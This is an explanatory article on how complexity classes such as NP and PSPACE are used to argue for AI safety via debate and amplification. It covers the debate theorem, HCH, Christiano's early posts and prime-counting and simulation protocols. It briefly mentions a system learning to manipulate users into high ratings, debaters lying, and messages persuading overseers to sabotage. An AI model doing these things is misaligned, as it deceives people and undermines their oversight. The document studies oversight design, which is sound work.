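# Complexity-class analogies for AI safety via debate and amplification

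## What do P, NP and PSPACE mean, and what are debate and amplification?

Debate and amplification are two proposals for training AI systems to do work that their human supervisors cannot check unaided. Researchers at OpenAI published papers on both in 2018. In a debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human, who picks the winner. In amplification, a human answers a hard question by breaking it into easier ones and passing those to copies of the AI system being trained. Dialogue systems in 2018 were too weak to test either idea on open-ended questions in ordinary language, so part of the case for debate rested on an analogy with computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time and memory they take to solve.

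Training needs a signal of how well the system did, and for many tasks a person has to provide it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by whether people can do them, judge them or do neither. People can label an image themselves, and a system can learn by copying them. Hardly anyone could control a simulated robot's joints to make it do a backflip, but anyone can watch an attempt and judge it. On some tasks people cannot judge the result either, because the behaviour is too hard to follow or the answer has a flaw too subtle for a human to catch. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls such work "beyond human scale" and gives economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. A supervisor could judge an economic policy by waiting several years and looking at growth, but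 that feedback is very slow. If the system is instead rewarded for something easy to measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, it may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

Irving and colleagues compared tasks that people can perform to a complexity class called P, and tasks that people can judge but not perform to another called NP. Debate was their attempt to handle tasks beyond both, and their claim about it concerns a third class, PSPACE.

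### Polynomial time and P

Complexity theory deals mostly with yes/no problems. *Classifying Problems into Complexity Classes* formally defines a problem as a set A of strings of symbols, where the task is to decide whether a given string x belongs to A. For example, "Is this number prime?" is a problem that covers all numbers, and "Is 91 prime?" is one instance of it.

Suppose a puzzle consists of n switches and a list of rules, each of which mentions a few of the switches. For example, a small puzzle might have three switches and two rules: at least one of switches 1 and 2 must be on, and exactly one of switches 2 and 3 must be on. The setting on, off, on obeys both rules. Anyone can check a setting by reading through the list once, so if the list gets twice as long, checking takes about twice as long.

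A program runs in polynomial time if its worst-case number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes/no problems that some polynomial-time program solves. Checking a given setting of the switches is in P. Finding a good setting by brute force can take far longer, because n switches have 2ⁿ settings. With 100 switches, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

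A complexity class describes how the time or memory needed to answer a question grows with the question's size, not how hard any one question is. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding the shortest round trip through a set of places. Yet in March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route through 24,978 places in Sweden, and by May 2004 researchers had shown that no shorter one exists. The computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on one computer, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*, and it did not produce an efficient method for other maps. Conversely, a problem whose best program takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is in P, but no computer could finish running that program on an input of length ten.

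### NP and its witnesses

The next problem is to decide, given only the rules, whether any setting satisfies them all. Finding such a setting may take a long search, but if one exists, it is short evidence for a "yes" answer, and a checker can confirm it quickly, whoever supplied it. Complexity theorists call this evidence a witness. NP is the class of yes/no problems for which every "yes" answer has a witness of polynomial length that a polynomial-time program can check, and for which no false witness passes the check when the true answer is no. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) gives jigsaws and Sudoku as everyday examples.

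Barrington and Maciel's undergraduate lecture *Proofs, Games, and Alternation* (2000) describes NP using two characters. Alice, who is clever, finds the witness, and Bob, who has only polynomial time, checks it. This is already a small model of supervision, because Bob does not have to trust Alice or be able to find the witness himself.

The definition of NP requires witnesses for "yes" answers but not for "no" answers. Barrington and Maciel give the example of a graph, which is a set of points with links between some of them. Alice must colour the points with three colours so that linked points never match. If a colouring exists, she can show it to Bob, but if none exists, then as far as anyone knows no message of polynomial length would convince him of that. Problems whose "no" answers have short witnesses make up a separate class, coNP. The Swedish tour has the same asymmetry. Anyone with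 the data could check the length of Helsgaun's route when he found it, but ruling out every shorter route took another fourteen months.

### Games, the polynomial hierarchy and PSPACE

A switch puzzle becomes a game when two players take turns. Alice wants the rules obeyed and Bob wants them broken. Alice sets switch 1, Bob sets switch 2, and then Alice sets switch 3. In the tiny puzzle, Alice wins by turning switch 1 on and, after Bob moves, setting switch 3 opposite to switch 2. But if Alice has to set switches 1 and 3 before Bob moves, Bob wins by setting switch 2 to match switch 3. Only the order of the moves has changed, not the rules or their solutions. If H(x₁, x₂, x₃) means that the switch settings obey the rules, ∃ means "there exists" and ∀ means "for all", then ∃x₁∀x₂∃x₃ H(x₁, x₂, x₃) is true and ∃x₁∃x₃∀x₂ H(x₁, x₂, x₃) is false.

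The polynomial hierarchy orders classes of problems by the number of such alternations. At the first level is NP, which has a single "there exists" in front of a polynomial-time check H. Its problems have the form ∃x H(q, x), where q is the question. The next level, Σ₂P, has the form ∃x∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that Alice has a move x that wins against every reply y. Each further level adds one alternation, and every level also has a counterpart that starts with "for all". Barrington and Maciel give the realistic example of deciding whether a circuit is the smallest that computes its function. Bob, who denies it, must name a smaller circuit, and Alice must reply with an input on which the two circuits give different outputs. The answer is yes exactly when Alice has a reply to every circuit Bob could name, and the referee only has to run both circuits on one input.

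Each rung has a fixed number of rounds, however large the question gets, while the full switch game has n turns for n switches. That game belongs to PSPACE, the class of yes/no problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. A program can find the winner by playing out one line of moves to the end, noting who won, then backing up a move and trying the alternative in the same memory. There are 2ⁿ final positions, but the program never stores more than the line it is exploring. The switch game is also one of the hardest problems in PSPACE, in the sense that a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every other problem in the class.

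Later arguments about amplification and debate use three larger classes. EXP contains the problems that a program can solve in exponential time, meaning at most 2 to the power of some polynomial in the input length. NEXP is the exponential-time version of NP. Its "yes" answers have witnesses that may be exponentially long, and a checker may take exponential time to verify them. R contains every yes/no problem that a program can solve with no limit on time or memory, as long as the program always halts.

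### What is proved and what is only believed

Some relations between these classes have short proofs. P lies inside NP because a checker that can solve the problem itself can ignore the witness. NP lies inside PSPACE because a program can try every possible witness in turn, reusing the same memory. The whole polynomial hierarchy also lies inside PSPACE, by the same back-up-and-retry search that solves the switch game. PSPACE lies inside EXP because a memory of m bits has only 2ᵐ states. A program that returned to an earlier state would loop forever, so a program that halts must do so within exponential time.

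Theorists have proved that P differs from EXP, so in the sequence P, NP, PSPACE, EXP, at least one class must be larger than the one before it. Nobody knows which, though most theorists believe that all three steps are real increases. Intuition about such questions has failed before. According to MIT Technology Review, testing whether a number is prime had been known to be in NP since the mid-1970s, but three computer scientists in Kanpur showed that it was in P only in 2002.

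P versus NP was still open in late 2026, after AI systems had produced a run of results on related questions. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that he had lowered his confidence that P and NP differ from 97% to 95% when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under that conjecture, puzzles much like the one with the switches take exponential time in the worst case. He raised his confidence to 96% after both companies released proofs that VP and VNP, which are algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different.

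Debate's claimed advantage depends on NP and PSPACE being different, which a proof that P and NP differ would not settle. Irving and colleagues contrast what a judge can learn from two debaters (PSPACE) with what the same judge can learn by direct judging (NP). If NP and PSPACE were equal, every answer that a debate could establish would also have a short witness, and one system presenting that witness would do as well as two systems arguing. The advantage is to that extent a conjecture, though few complexity theorists doubt it.

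### The debate game

The game that Irving and colleagues proposed has two debaters, both AI systems, and a human judge. It runs in five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements and decides who wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's win is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

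For step 4, Irving and colleagues suggest instructing the judge that "the winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The debate is for training, so once the system is in use, it can stop after step 2 and give its answer.

AI safety via debate gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. A judge who decided at this point might pick Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport, which the judge may have forgotten, will not arrive in time. The judge might now pick Alaska, but Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side can think of nothing more to say that could change the judge's mind, and resigns. Alice cannot switch to Hawaii halfway through, because a debater who changes its line of argument concedes that the old one failed, and loses.

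All this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat it as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. In their theorem, they avoid the question by idealising the players. A polynomial-time algorithm H replaces the human judge, the debaters have unlimited computing power, and play is optimal, meaning that both debaters choose the best possible statement at every turn. Under those conditions, debate can settle any question in PSPACE. To debate whether Alice wins the switch game, for example, the debaters play it, and the judge only has to check the final setting against the rules. Irving and colleagues add that such arguments "are analogies only", since they do not expect any practical learning algorithm to achieve all of PSPACE.

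### Amplification and HCH

In amplification, the human answers a question with help from copies of the model being trained. Christiano and colleagues write H for the human expert (elsewhere in this literature, H stands for the judge) and X for the model. Given a question Q, the human repeatedly thinks of a useful subquestion and has a copy of X answer it. After a fixed number of subquestions, the human combines these answers into an answer to Q. Christiano and colleagues call the system made up of the human and the copies Amplify^H(X). X then learns to predict this system's answers, so the human has better assistants in the next round of training.

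At first X answers at random and can't help the human, so it can learn to answer only the questions that the human can answer alone. With X's help on those, the human can answer slightly harder questions, which X then learns to answer too. Christiano and colleagues write that, if all goes well, X ends up approximating "an exponentially large team of copies of H".

One of their test problems shows how the splitting works. A function assigns −1, 0 or 1 to every string of six bits, and the task is to add up its values over all strings that match a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\*, where a star stands for either bit. That sum equals the sum for 00\*1\*\* plus the sum for 01\*1\*\*. Four rounds of splitting reduce the task to sixteen values, and each team member only has to look up one value or add two numbers.

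On this and four other toy problems, models trained with amplification learned almost as fast as models trained in the ordinary way on correct answers. Amplification needed tens of thousands of example decompositions from the expert, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But the expert was a hand-written program, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not address whether people can break up the questions they care about.

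In amplification, an independent copy of X answers each subquestion, whereas in debate, a debater with a position to defend answers it.

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the idealised limit of amplification. It consists of a human who answers a question with help from copies of HCH, each of which is another human who can consult further copies. Nobody could assemble such a tree of people, but theorists can study the answers it would give without considering how well any particular model has learned to imitate it.

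## What did the blog posts before 2018 claim about supervising a stronger system?

Christiano had worked on both ideas for several years before the 2018 papers, mostly in blog posts. *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* lists about forty of the early ones. Many discuss how a person can supervise a more capable system, and they are written in ordinary prose, with few definitions and almost no proofs.

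*Approval-directed bootstrapping* starts from an AI system that does whatever its overseer would approve of. Such a system works best with a very smart overseer, which Christiano proposed to get by giving the overseer more time to think. Someone who thinks for a long time can oversee a system slightly smarter than they are, that system can oversee a slightly smarter one, and so on. According to the post, this continues until technology, rather than the overseer's ability, limits the system's intelligence. This is a strong claim, because it means oversight sets no limit on how far the system can surpass the human who started the chain. But the chain stops at any level where even long thought is not enough to oversee the next system.

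### Humans Consulting HCH

In Christiano's *Humans consulting HCH*, posted on 29 January 2016, the copies are a question-answering machine that imitates the human perfectly. Christiano called HCH his best precisely specified model of "a human's enlightened judgment", but considered it problematic.

He also defined three versions that replace the perfect imitation with something real:

- HCHᴾ uses a prediction algorithm P. Its answer is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ.
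- max-HCHᴬ uses a reinforcement learning algorithm A, which learns by trying to get high scores. Its answer is whatever A produces when it tries to maximise the score from a human who can consult max-HCHᴬ.
- HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ uses a market, in which traders estimate what a human would say after consulting HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ.

HCHᴾ differs from P's prediction of HCH. One can train HCHᴾ by showing a real person P's answers and seeing what the person says. Predicting HCH itself would generally give better answers, but there is no HCH to supply the training data.

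Their definitions imply that none of these systems can be more capable than the predictor, learner or traders inside it. Christiano hoped that they would be just as capable and would still reflect the human's judgement, but he wrote, "I honestly don't know whether we should expect them to match the underlying capabilities." He guessed that max-HCHᴬ probably could and called the other two "much dicier". He gave no reason for the difference. One possible reason is that the human in max-HCHᴬ only has to score an answer, whereas the human in HCHᴾ has to come up with it. Irving and colleagues later compared this distinction between judging and doing to NP and P.

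Christiano was just as unsure whether the systems would follow the human's judgement. A human who refuses to act on suspicious advice makes the system safer but less capable.

### Strong HCH and the size of a message

Each person in HCH has limited time, so a hard question must be split among many people. Ought, a research organisation that worked on Christiano's schemes, reviewed them in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. The review gives each human H 15 minutes and describes an algorithm f(x, n) that takes a task x and may call H at most n times. If every H can pass subquestions to further copies, HCH is the limiting case in which n has no bound.

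With plain-text messages, this fails on some simple tasks. Nobody can read a list of a million items in 15 minutes, so the first H cannot receive a request to sort one. Ought's remedy is to let messages contain pointers. A pointer is a label for a piece of data, and H can open it or pass it on unopened. H then receives a long list as its first item and a pointer to the rest.

According to Ought, strong HCH, another of Christiano's proposals, lets a pointer stand for another agent at a particular moment as well as for data. H can then send that agent a follow-up question or give the pointer to someone else. In the later complexity proofs, strong HCH means any HCH whose messages may contain pointers to objects of any size, while weak HCH limits messages to short plain text.

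Christiano built these devices into a scheme called meta-execution, for which he published code. The question and everything derived from it form a tree of messages, and an agent sees only a few messages at a time. Each computation starts with a budget, for example 10⁹ operations. Opening or sending a message uses one operation, and an agent that asks for help must give the helper part of its own budget.

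Ought states that such a scheme, with pointers and recursion, is computationally universal, meaning it can carry out any computation that any computer can. One argument uses a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that follows fixed rules to read and write symbols, one at a time, on an endless tape. Each H performs a single step and needs to see only the symbol at the current position, with pointers to the tape on either side, so 15 minutes is enough for each H however long the whole computation runs.

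This answers the worry about short working days, but it doesn't limit the number of calls, which could be more than a real training process could imitate. It also shows only that a team of humans can run any program, and someone still has to know which program to run. No one has a program for advising on how to invest $100,000 for the greatest social good, which is one of Ought's sample tasks.

### Capability amplification and its obstructions

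In October 2016 Christiano posed the general problem he called capability amplification. Given a policy A, meaning any rule for turning inputs into outputs, the task is to use A to implement a strictly better policy A⁺, which may be much slower. In his example, A cannot determine whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. A person with twenty seconds asks A how to measure solubility and then how much of each dissolves in a litre. A outputs 360 grams of salt and 2 kilograms of sugar, so the person concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble.

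Christiano then asked how far repeated amplification could go. A policy C is reachable from A if A⁺ is at least as good as C, or if there is an intermediate policy B such that B is reachable from A and C is reachable from B. Ideally, every policy would be reachable from the trivial policy ∅, which does nothing. An obstruction divides the policies into a lower and an upper set so that amplifying a policy in the lower set never gives one as good as any policy in the upper set. Christiano wanted research to produce a method that reaches many policies and a matching obstruction, which implies that no method reaches more. Complexity theorists aim for the same kind of match when they try to show that a scheme solves every problem in a class and none outside it.

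The obstruction Christiano found most interesting concerns ideas too complicated for any one copy of the human to understand. For example, a group of people who have never encountered calculus might have to write a very good textbook on general relativity, with each person working for only a single day. It may be impossible to teach any of them the theory in a day. The understanding would then have to be spread over many people who each lack it, and they would still have to write correct sentences about the theory. Christiano offered no solution and wrote only that this sounded like a hard problem.

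He had an argument close to a proof for another obstruction. Suppose a person's brain contains a random function f, which assigns 0 or 1 to every string of bits, and the only way to learn its value on a string is to give the person the string at one bit per second. An amplification procedure that lasts N seconds can obtain f's value only on strings of at most N bits. If a policy can be implemented using just those values, so can its amplified version, because amplification combines what the policy already provides with what the person can say in N seconds, and both depend on f only for strings of at most N bits. So no number of rounds produces a policy that needs f's value on a longer string.

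Christiano also considered that a day's conversation might not reveal what people value. He thought this could be a real obstruction but not an important one, because a system with a basic grasp of human preferences could remain under human control and learn the rest later.

### Can people who see only simple questions still reason about anything?

Some skills, such as translation, don't split into parts. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of these proposals, gave this example. Someone who has learned French from examples can translate a sentence without being able to say how, and a team in which nobody sees the whole sentence will translate it worse. Christiano accepted worse performance for the sake of security. A clever enough message might persuade a well-meaning person to sabotage the group, and he hoped to prevent this by showing people only simple messages.

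For this he needed a measure of how complicated a question is. He imagined a person who picks questions at random. Half of the time, this person picks a random question and then a random subquestion that comes up in answering it. If µ(Q) is the probability of picking Q, the complexity of Q is k(Q) = −log µ(Q). A question with a one in a thousand chance of being picked has a complexity of about ten bits.

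Subquestions tend to be simpler on the measure µ because many different questions lead to them. "When did it happen?" might come from a question about the Great Depression or one about the Spanish flu. If answering a question takes N subquestions, and Q′ comes up in answering Q₁, Q₂, …, then µ(Q′) is at least the sum of all the µ(Qᵢ) divided by 2N. So Q′ is simpler than any Qᵢ that accounts for less than 1/(2N) of that sum. With N = 16 the fraction is 1/32, so the subquestion must leave out about five bits of information about the question it came from for this bound to show that it is simpler.

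Christiano was sure that this was not the right definition. It measures how unlikely someone is to ask a question, not complexity in the sense of P and NP, since a very common question can take an enormous computation to answer.

People who see only simple questions can also use less of what they know. Christiano imagined an overseer who could answer only the billion most common queries, and asked whether enough copies of this overseer could form arbitrarily smart groups, a property he called universality, or would get stuck at some level. If the overseer had this property, consulting a table of a billion stored answers often enough could produce arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour. He left the question open, but conceded that the group would fail at some problems a single person can solve, because it would lack the necessary knowledge.

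### A judge who settles bets

Christiano's *Of arguments and wagers* is closer to debate. Alice and Bob disagree, and Judy has to decide between them with much less time and knowledge than they have. She invites them to bet on what she would conclude if she heard the arguments. If they accept roughly the same odds, she uses those odds as her estimate without hearing the arguments. If each is willing to bet at 2:1 on winning, she can bet against both and make a guaranteed profit, which pays for the time she spends listening.

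The same rule applies to every claim they make. Suppose the question is how many trees there are in North America. Both know the facts, but Bob lies. Alice asks for separate figures for Canada, the United States and Mexico, and at least one of Bob's figures must be wrong. They divide that country into smaller areas and keep dividing until they disagree about a single hill, where Judy can see who is right. She never examines the areas they agree on. If each division halves the area, twenty divisions narrow the dispute to about a millionth of the continent.

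The post gives a rough estimate of the gain. Alice and Bob bet with minutes of Judy's attention, and if there are N comparable claims, no bet should exceed about 1/√N of the total supply, or luck matters too much. The bets together can then add up to √N times the supply. With 10,000 claims, Judy could use conclusions that would have taken her 100 times as long to check directly. Christiano adds that this gap "can grow exponentially" if each claim has its own recursive argument behind it. These gains depend on Alice and Bob being able to predict Judy's conclusions and being unwilling to risk much on a lie.

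### The human as a subroutine

We found no post from before May 2018 in which Christiano states these claims in terms of complexity classes. *Of arguments and wagers* mentions polynomial time only as a technical meaning of "efficient" that Bob is not allowed to rely on if Judy would have understood the word differently.

In October 2016, Christiano treated the human as a component of a computation. He wrote H for the input-output behaviour of a human with their other tools, and described A⁺, the amplified version of a policy A, as "a simple computation that uses H and A as subroutines". If the starting policy is ∅, which does nothing, then ∅⁺ uses only H. Amplifying again gives ∅⁺⁺, which uses H and ∅⁺, so it also ultimately uses only H. Under some simple assumptions, the sequence converges to a policy Ω that is very similar to HCH. Christiano noted that the computations in the sequence require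 exponentially large amounts of computation and that Ω is uncomputable.

In this account, H has a time limit, but Christiano did not specify which functions H can compute, so the account does not determine a complexity class for Ω. The 2018 debate theorem does determine a class, because it assumes that the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm.

### How much stronger, and by what measure?

*Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, gives the goal as "arbitrarily powerful AGI assistants" that only try to help their operators. AGI is artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most tasks. The FAQ illustrates the benefit with what 1,000 competent people could do in ten years. That is 10,000 person-years of work, a large amount but far less than an arbitrarily powerful assistant could do.

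The FAQ also explains that in each round of training, the new system is stronger than the previous one but much weaker than the amplified team that supervises it. So the team never has to supervise anything stronger than itself, although the system does become stronger than the unaided human. How much stronger depends on how many rounds work and how much each one adds, and the FAQ gives no figure for either.

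*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) compares capability amplification with DeepMind's Go-playing program, which improves in a similar loop. AlphaGo Zero looks ahead from the current position to find better moves than its neural network would choose alone, then trains the network to predict those moves. In Go, the better player is the one who wins more games. For policies in general, Christiano's 2016 definition counted policy A as at least as good as policy B if "we" would be at least as happy with A in any situation likely to arise. This definition can rank two policies, but it doesn't relate a task's difficulty to the time or memory a supervisor has.

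Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) complained in March 2018 that much was still unspecified. He could not see "any concrete setup and consistent simultaneous setting of the variables" under which the whole scheme would work, and he thought Christiano's answers to some objections made other difficulties worse.

Ought came closer to a claim that someone could prove or refute. It wanted a guarantee that, for any task and any "achievable" quality of solution, the system could reach that quality with a finite amount of computation. But a finite computation could still take longer than the age of the universe, and Ought did not define "achievable". Turning this into a theorem would require specifying which tasks count, how fast the number of calls may grow with the size of the task, and what a human can do in 15 minutes.

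## How does debate get from NP to PSPACE?

Irving and colleagues wanted to show that a debate can lead a judge to correct answers that the judge could not find alone. Nobody has a mathematical model of a human judge that would support such a proof, so they represented the human's unaided abilities with a polynomial-time algorithm, H. If all of an AI system's feedback comes from H, the questions it can learn to answer depend on how many statements H receives before deciding.

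### Zero, one and two statements

With no statements, H computes the answer H(q) from the question q alone. A model can then learn to copy H's answers through supervised learning. H can answer questions in P this way, because H is a polynomial-time algorithm.

With one statement, a model reads q and outputs some x, and H(q, x) is 1 if H accepts x and 0 if it does not. Through reinforcement learning, the model tries different outputs and learns to produce those that score 1. A perfect model scores the maximum of H(q, x) over all x. That maximum is 1 exactly when ∃x H(q, x) is true, so the questions it can answer are those in NP, at least if H may not cross-examine the model with random questions. If an imperfect model scores 0, there may be no acceptable x, or the model may have missed one.

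With two statements, Alice outputs x, Bob sees it and outputs y, and H decides who has won. Alice's reward is H(q, x, y) and Bob's is 1 − H(q, x, y). If both play perfectly, Alice's reward is

max over x of (min over y of H(q, x, y)),

which is 1 exactly when ∃x∀y H(q, x, y) is true. This is the form of the questions in Σ₂P, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

Sudan (2003), in slides for an MIT course, gives a problem of this form: deciding whether a logical formula has a shorter equivalent. This is the smallest-circuit question with the roles reversed. Suppose an alarm sounds if sensors A and B are both on, or if A is on and B is off. Alice claims that the shorter rule "sound if A is on" is equivalent. To refute her, Bob has to name sensor readings for which the two rules give different results, and there are none. If she had proposed "sound if B is on", he could have replied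 "A on, B off", because the original alarm sounds in that case and hers does not. Without Bob, H might have to try every combination of readings, and 100 sensors have 2¹⁰⁰ of them.

### The rest of the ladder

Each further statement adds one more "there exists" or "for all" in front of H. Irving and colleagues set out the correspondence in a table, roughly as follows:

| Statements | Question that optimal play settles | Class | Training method |
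|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P | Supervised learning |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | Reinforcement learning |
| 2 | ∃x∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | Self-play in a two-round game |
| n (fixed) | ∃x₁∀x₂∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, …, xₙ) | ΣₙP | Self-play in an n-round game |
| Polynomially many | The same, with more statements for longer questions | PSPACE | Self-play in a game of variable length |

In self-play, a model improves by playing against itself, as AlphaGo Zero did. The judge has the same power in every row, and only the length of the debate changes.

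As with the switch game, debate reaches PSPACE when the number of statements can grow with the length of the question. If every question gets ten statements, debate stays at the tenth level of the polynomial hierarchy.

Nobody has proved that longer debates settle more questions. If P equals NP, every level of the hierarchy equals P, and H could do without the debaters for any fixed number of rounds. Fortnow (2005) explains in *Beyond NP* that if the hierarchy as a whole equals PSPACE, a single level must already contain all of PSPACE. Some fixed number of statements would then be enough for every PSPACE question.

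### The theorem and its proof

*AI safety via debate* proves (Theorem 1) that debates of polynomial length can solve any question in PSPACE if we can train agents to play debate optimally, with any polynomial-time algorithm as the judge.

The proof is short because the switch game is already known to be PSPACE-complete. This means that the game is itself a PSPACE problem and that a polynomial-time program can translate any PSPACE question into a list of rules for the switches, so that the player who moves first can force a win exactly when the answer is yes. To decide a question, H translates it into rules. Alice, arguing for "yes", then plays the game against Bob, arguing for "no", with Alice moving first.

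Alice has a winning strategy if the true answer is yes, and Bob has one if it is no, so the debater defending the true answer wins under optimal play. The translation produces only polynomially many switches, so the debate has polynomial length.

Two features of the theorem make it easy to prove. First, whoever sets up the debate can pick a different algorithm H for each kind of question, and H never makes a mistake. Second, the debate doesn't have to resemble an argument about the question. Even if someone managed to state a question about economic policy precisely enough to translate, the debaters would spend the whole time setting switches, and a human watching would learn nothing about economics except the verdict.

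### Counting primes

Irving and colleagues also give an example that looks more like an argument, in which the debaters count the primes below some limit. It works like Christiano's dispute over the number of trees in North America.

There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice claims there are seven. Bob disagrees, so she has to split the range in half and give a count for each half. Her two counts must add up to seven. Bob then picks the half he disputes, and they repeat the procedure there.

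| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the halves | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | 0 at 14, 1 at 15 | 15 |

After four halvings, Alice is committed to the claim that 15 is prime. H tests that one number, finds that it is 3 × 5, and declares Bob the winner.

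Alice could have put the error somewhere else, but she could not have eliminated it. If her count for a range is wrong, at least one of her counts for its halves must also be wrong, because two correct counts would add up to the true total. So Bob always has a false claim to pursue. If she had given the true total, six, she could have given the true count for every half, and Bob would have ended up disputing a true statement about a single number whichever halves he chose.

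The debate's advantage over testing every number grows quickly with the range. For numbers of up to 100 bits, testing each one would take 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, tests. The debate takes 100 rounds. In each round Alice states two counts of at most about 100 bits and Bob chooses a half, so the entire debate fits into roughly 20,000 bits, or 2.5 kilobytes. H checks 100 additions and tests one number. The known faster ways of counting primes also take time exponential in the number of digits.

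The debaters can use fewer rounds if they make longer statements. If Alice divides each range into 1,024 parts instead of two, ten rounds are enough for the 100-bit range, because 1,024¹⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰. But H then has to add up 1,024 counts in every round.

### Exact counts and estimates

The same protocol works for any property that H can check, not just for being prime. Leslie Valiant defined the class #P (pronounced "sharp P") in 1979. It consists of functions that count witnesses. For an input x, such a function gives the number of strings y that a polynomial-time check accepts. Seinosuke Toda proved, as Fortnow describes, that every problem in the polynomial hierarchy reduces to exact counting, so a polynomial-time judge who could obtain exact counts could solve any problem in the hierarchy.

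That also makes it unlikely that debaters can settle every counting question in a fixed number of rounds. If they could, the hardest counting problems would lie at some level of the hierarchy, and all levels above a certain point would be the same.

Approximate counts are easier than exact ones. Larry Stockmeyer proved that a polynomial-time program can estimate any #P function to within one part in any chosen polynomial if it can get answers to Σ₂P questions. Yes/no questions about such an estimate therefore lie no higher than the third level of the hierarchy, so a debate with three statements can settle them. Irving and colleagues write that even the average of a large data set requires a debate of at least logarithmic depth. This is true of the halving protocol, but Stockmeyer's result implies that three statements can be enough for a good estimate. A person would find those statements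 much harder to follow than a series of counts.

Irving and colleagues say in an aside that #P is strictly inside PSPACE. A program with polynomial memory can compute any #P function by trying all the strings and keeping a running total, so #P is contained in PSPACE, but nobody has proved that the containment is strict. Comparing the two classes requires turning #P's functions into yes/no problems, for example by taking everything that a polynomial-time program can decide when it can look up the values of #P functions. That class lies between P and PSPACE, and nobody has ruled out that P and PSPACE are equal, in which case all three would be the same. Theorem 1 doesn't depend on whether the containment is strict.

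### Why one line of argument is enough

A complete proof of Alice's total would give the counts for every half, quarter and so on, forming a tree with 2¹⁰⁰ leaves. H sees only one path through it. Normally, one correct step is weak evidence that a whole proof is correct, so it may seem odd that H can trust the total after checking a single number.

H can accept Alice's total after checking one path because Bob chose that path. He wants Alice to lose, so he would have led the debate to a wrong count if there were one. Assuming Bob plays optimally, if Alice's counts hold up on the path he chose, they would have held up on every other path too. If he picked halves at random instead, he would almost always miss a single wrong leaf among 2¹⁰⁰, and H would accept a false total.

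The rules also have to let a debater win by finding a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, even if the opponent made several. Irving and colleagues contrast this with competitive debating, where speakers lose points for leaving any of the other side's arguments unanswered. They think human judges may find the rule unintuitive. If Bob makes two points and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading, a judge may still believe the stronger one.

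Alice must also be unable to change her story when Bob moves to a different branch. Irving and colleagues tested how much this matters in a small experiment with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Two search programs saw a whole image and took turns revealing one pixel at a time to the judge, a neural network that saw only those pixels. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. Neither could misreport a pixel, but each could choose which pixels to show.

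The judge recognised 59.4% of the digits from six randomly chosen pixels. The honest player won 88.9% of the games when the liar had to commit to a false digit at the start, and 74.4% when the liar could choose one later, depending on how the game went. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2%, 85.2% and 59.7%. The liar could pick any of the nine false digits in both versions, so the difference comes from being able to switch during the game. Irving and colleagues connect this to the theory, since a debater who declares the argument in advance leaves the other side fewer possible arguments to cover.

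### Long simulations

Halving also works for very long computations. Suppose a deterministic machine starts in state u, and Alice claims that it will be in state v after 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) steps. Bob disagrees. Alice names a state w and claims that the machine is in w at the halfway point. Bob then disputes either the first half, from u to w, or the second half, from w to v. After forty rounds, they disagree about a single step, and H runs that step to see who is right.

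If v is wrong, at least one half of Alice's claim is false, whichever midpoint w she chooses. If w is also wrong, Bob disputes the first half. If w is right, the machine could not have gone from w to v, so Bob disputes the second half.

This protocol can replace the switch game in the proof of Theorem 1, because it covers every problem in PSPACE. A program that uses m bits of memory and eventually halts does so within about 2ᵐ steps, so Alice and Bob need about m rounds to get down to one step. Alice writes out a full state of about m bits in each round, so the debate has about m² bits. A program with 1,000 bits of memory might run for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, far more than any physical computer could carry out, but the debate about its result would take about a million bits. Barrington and Maciel call this the Savitch game, after Walter Savitch, who used the same halving to prove an earlier theorem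 about memory.

H does very little work in this debate, but Alice and Bob may do an enormous amount. An honest debater may have to run half of a 2¹⁰⁰⁰-step computation to name its correct midpoint. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras set out to remove this requirement in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023).

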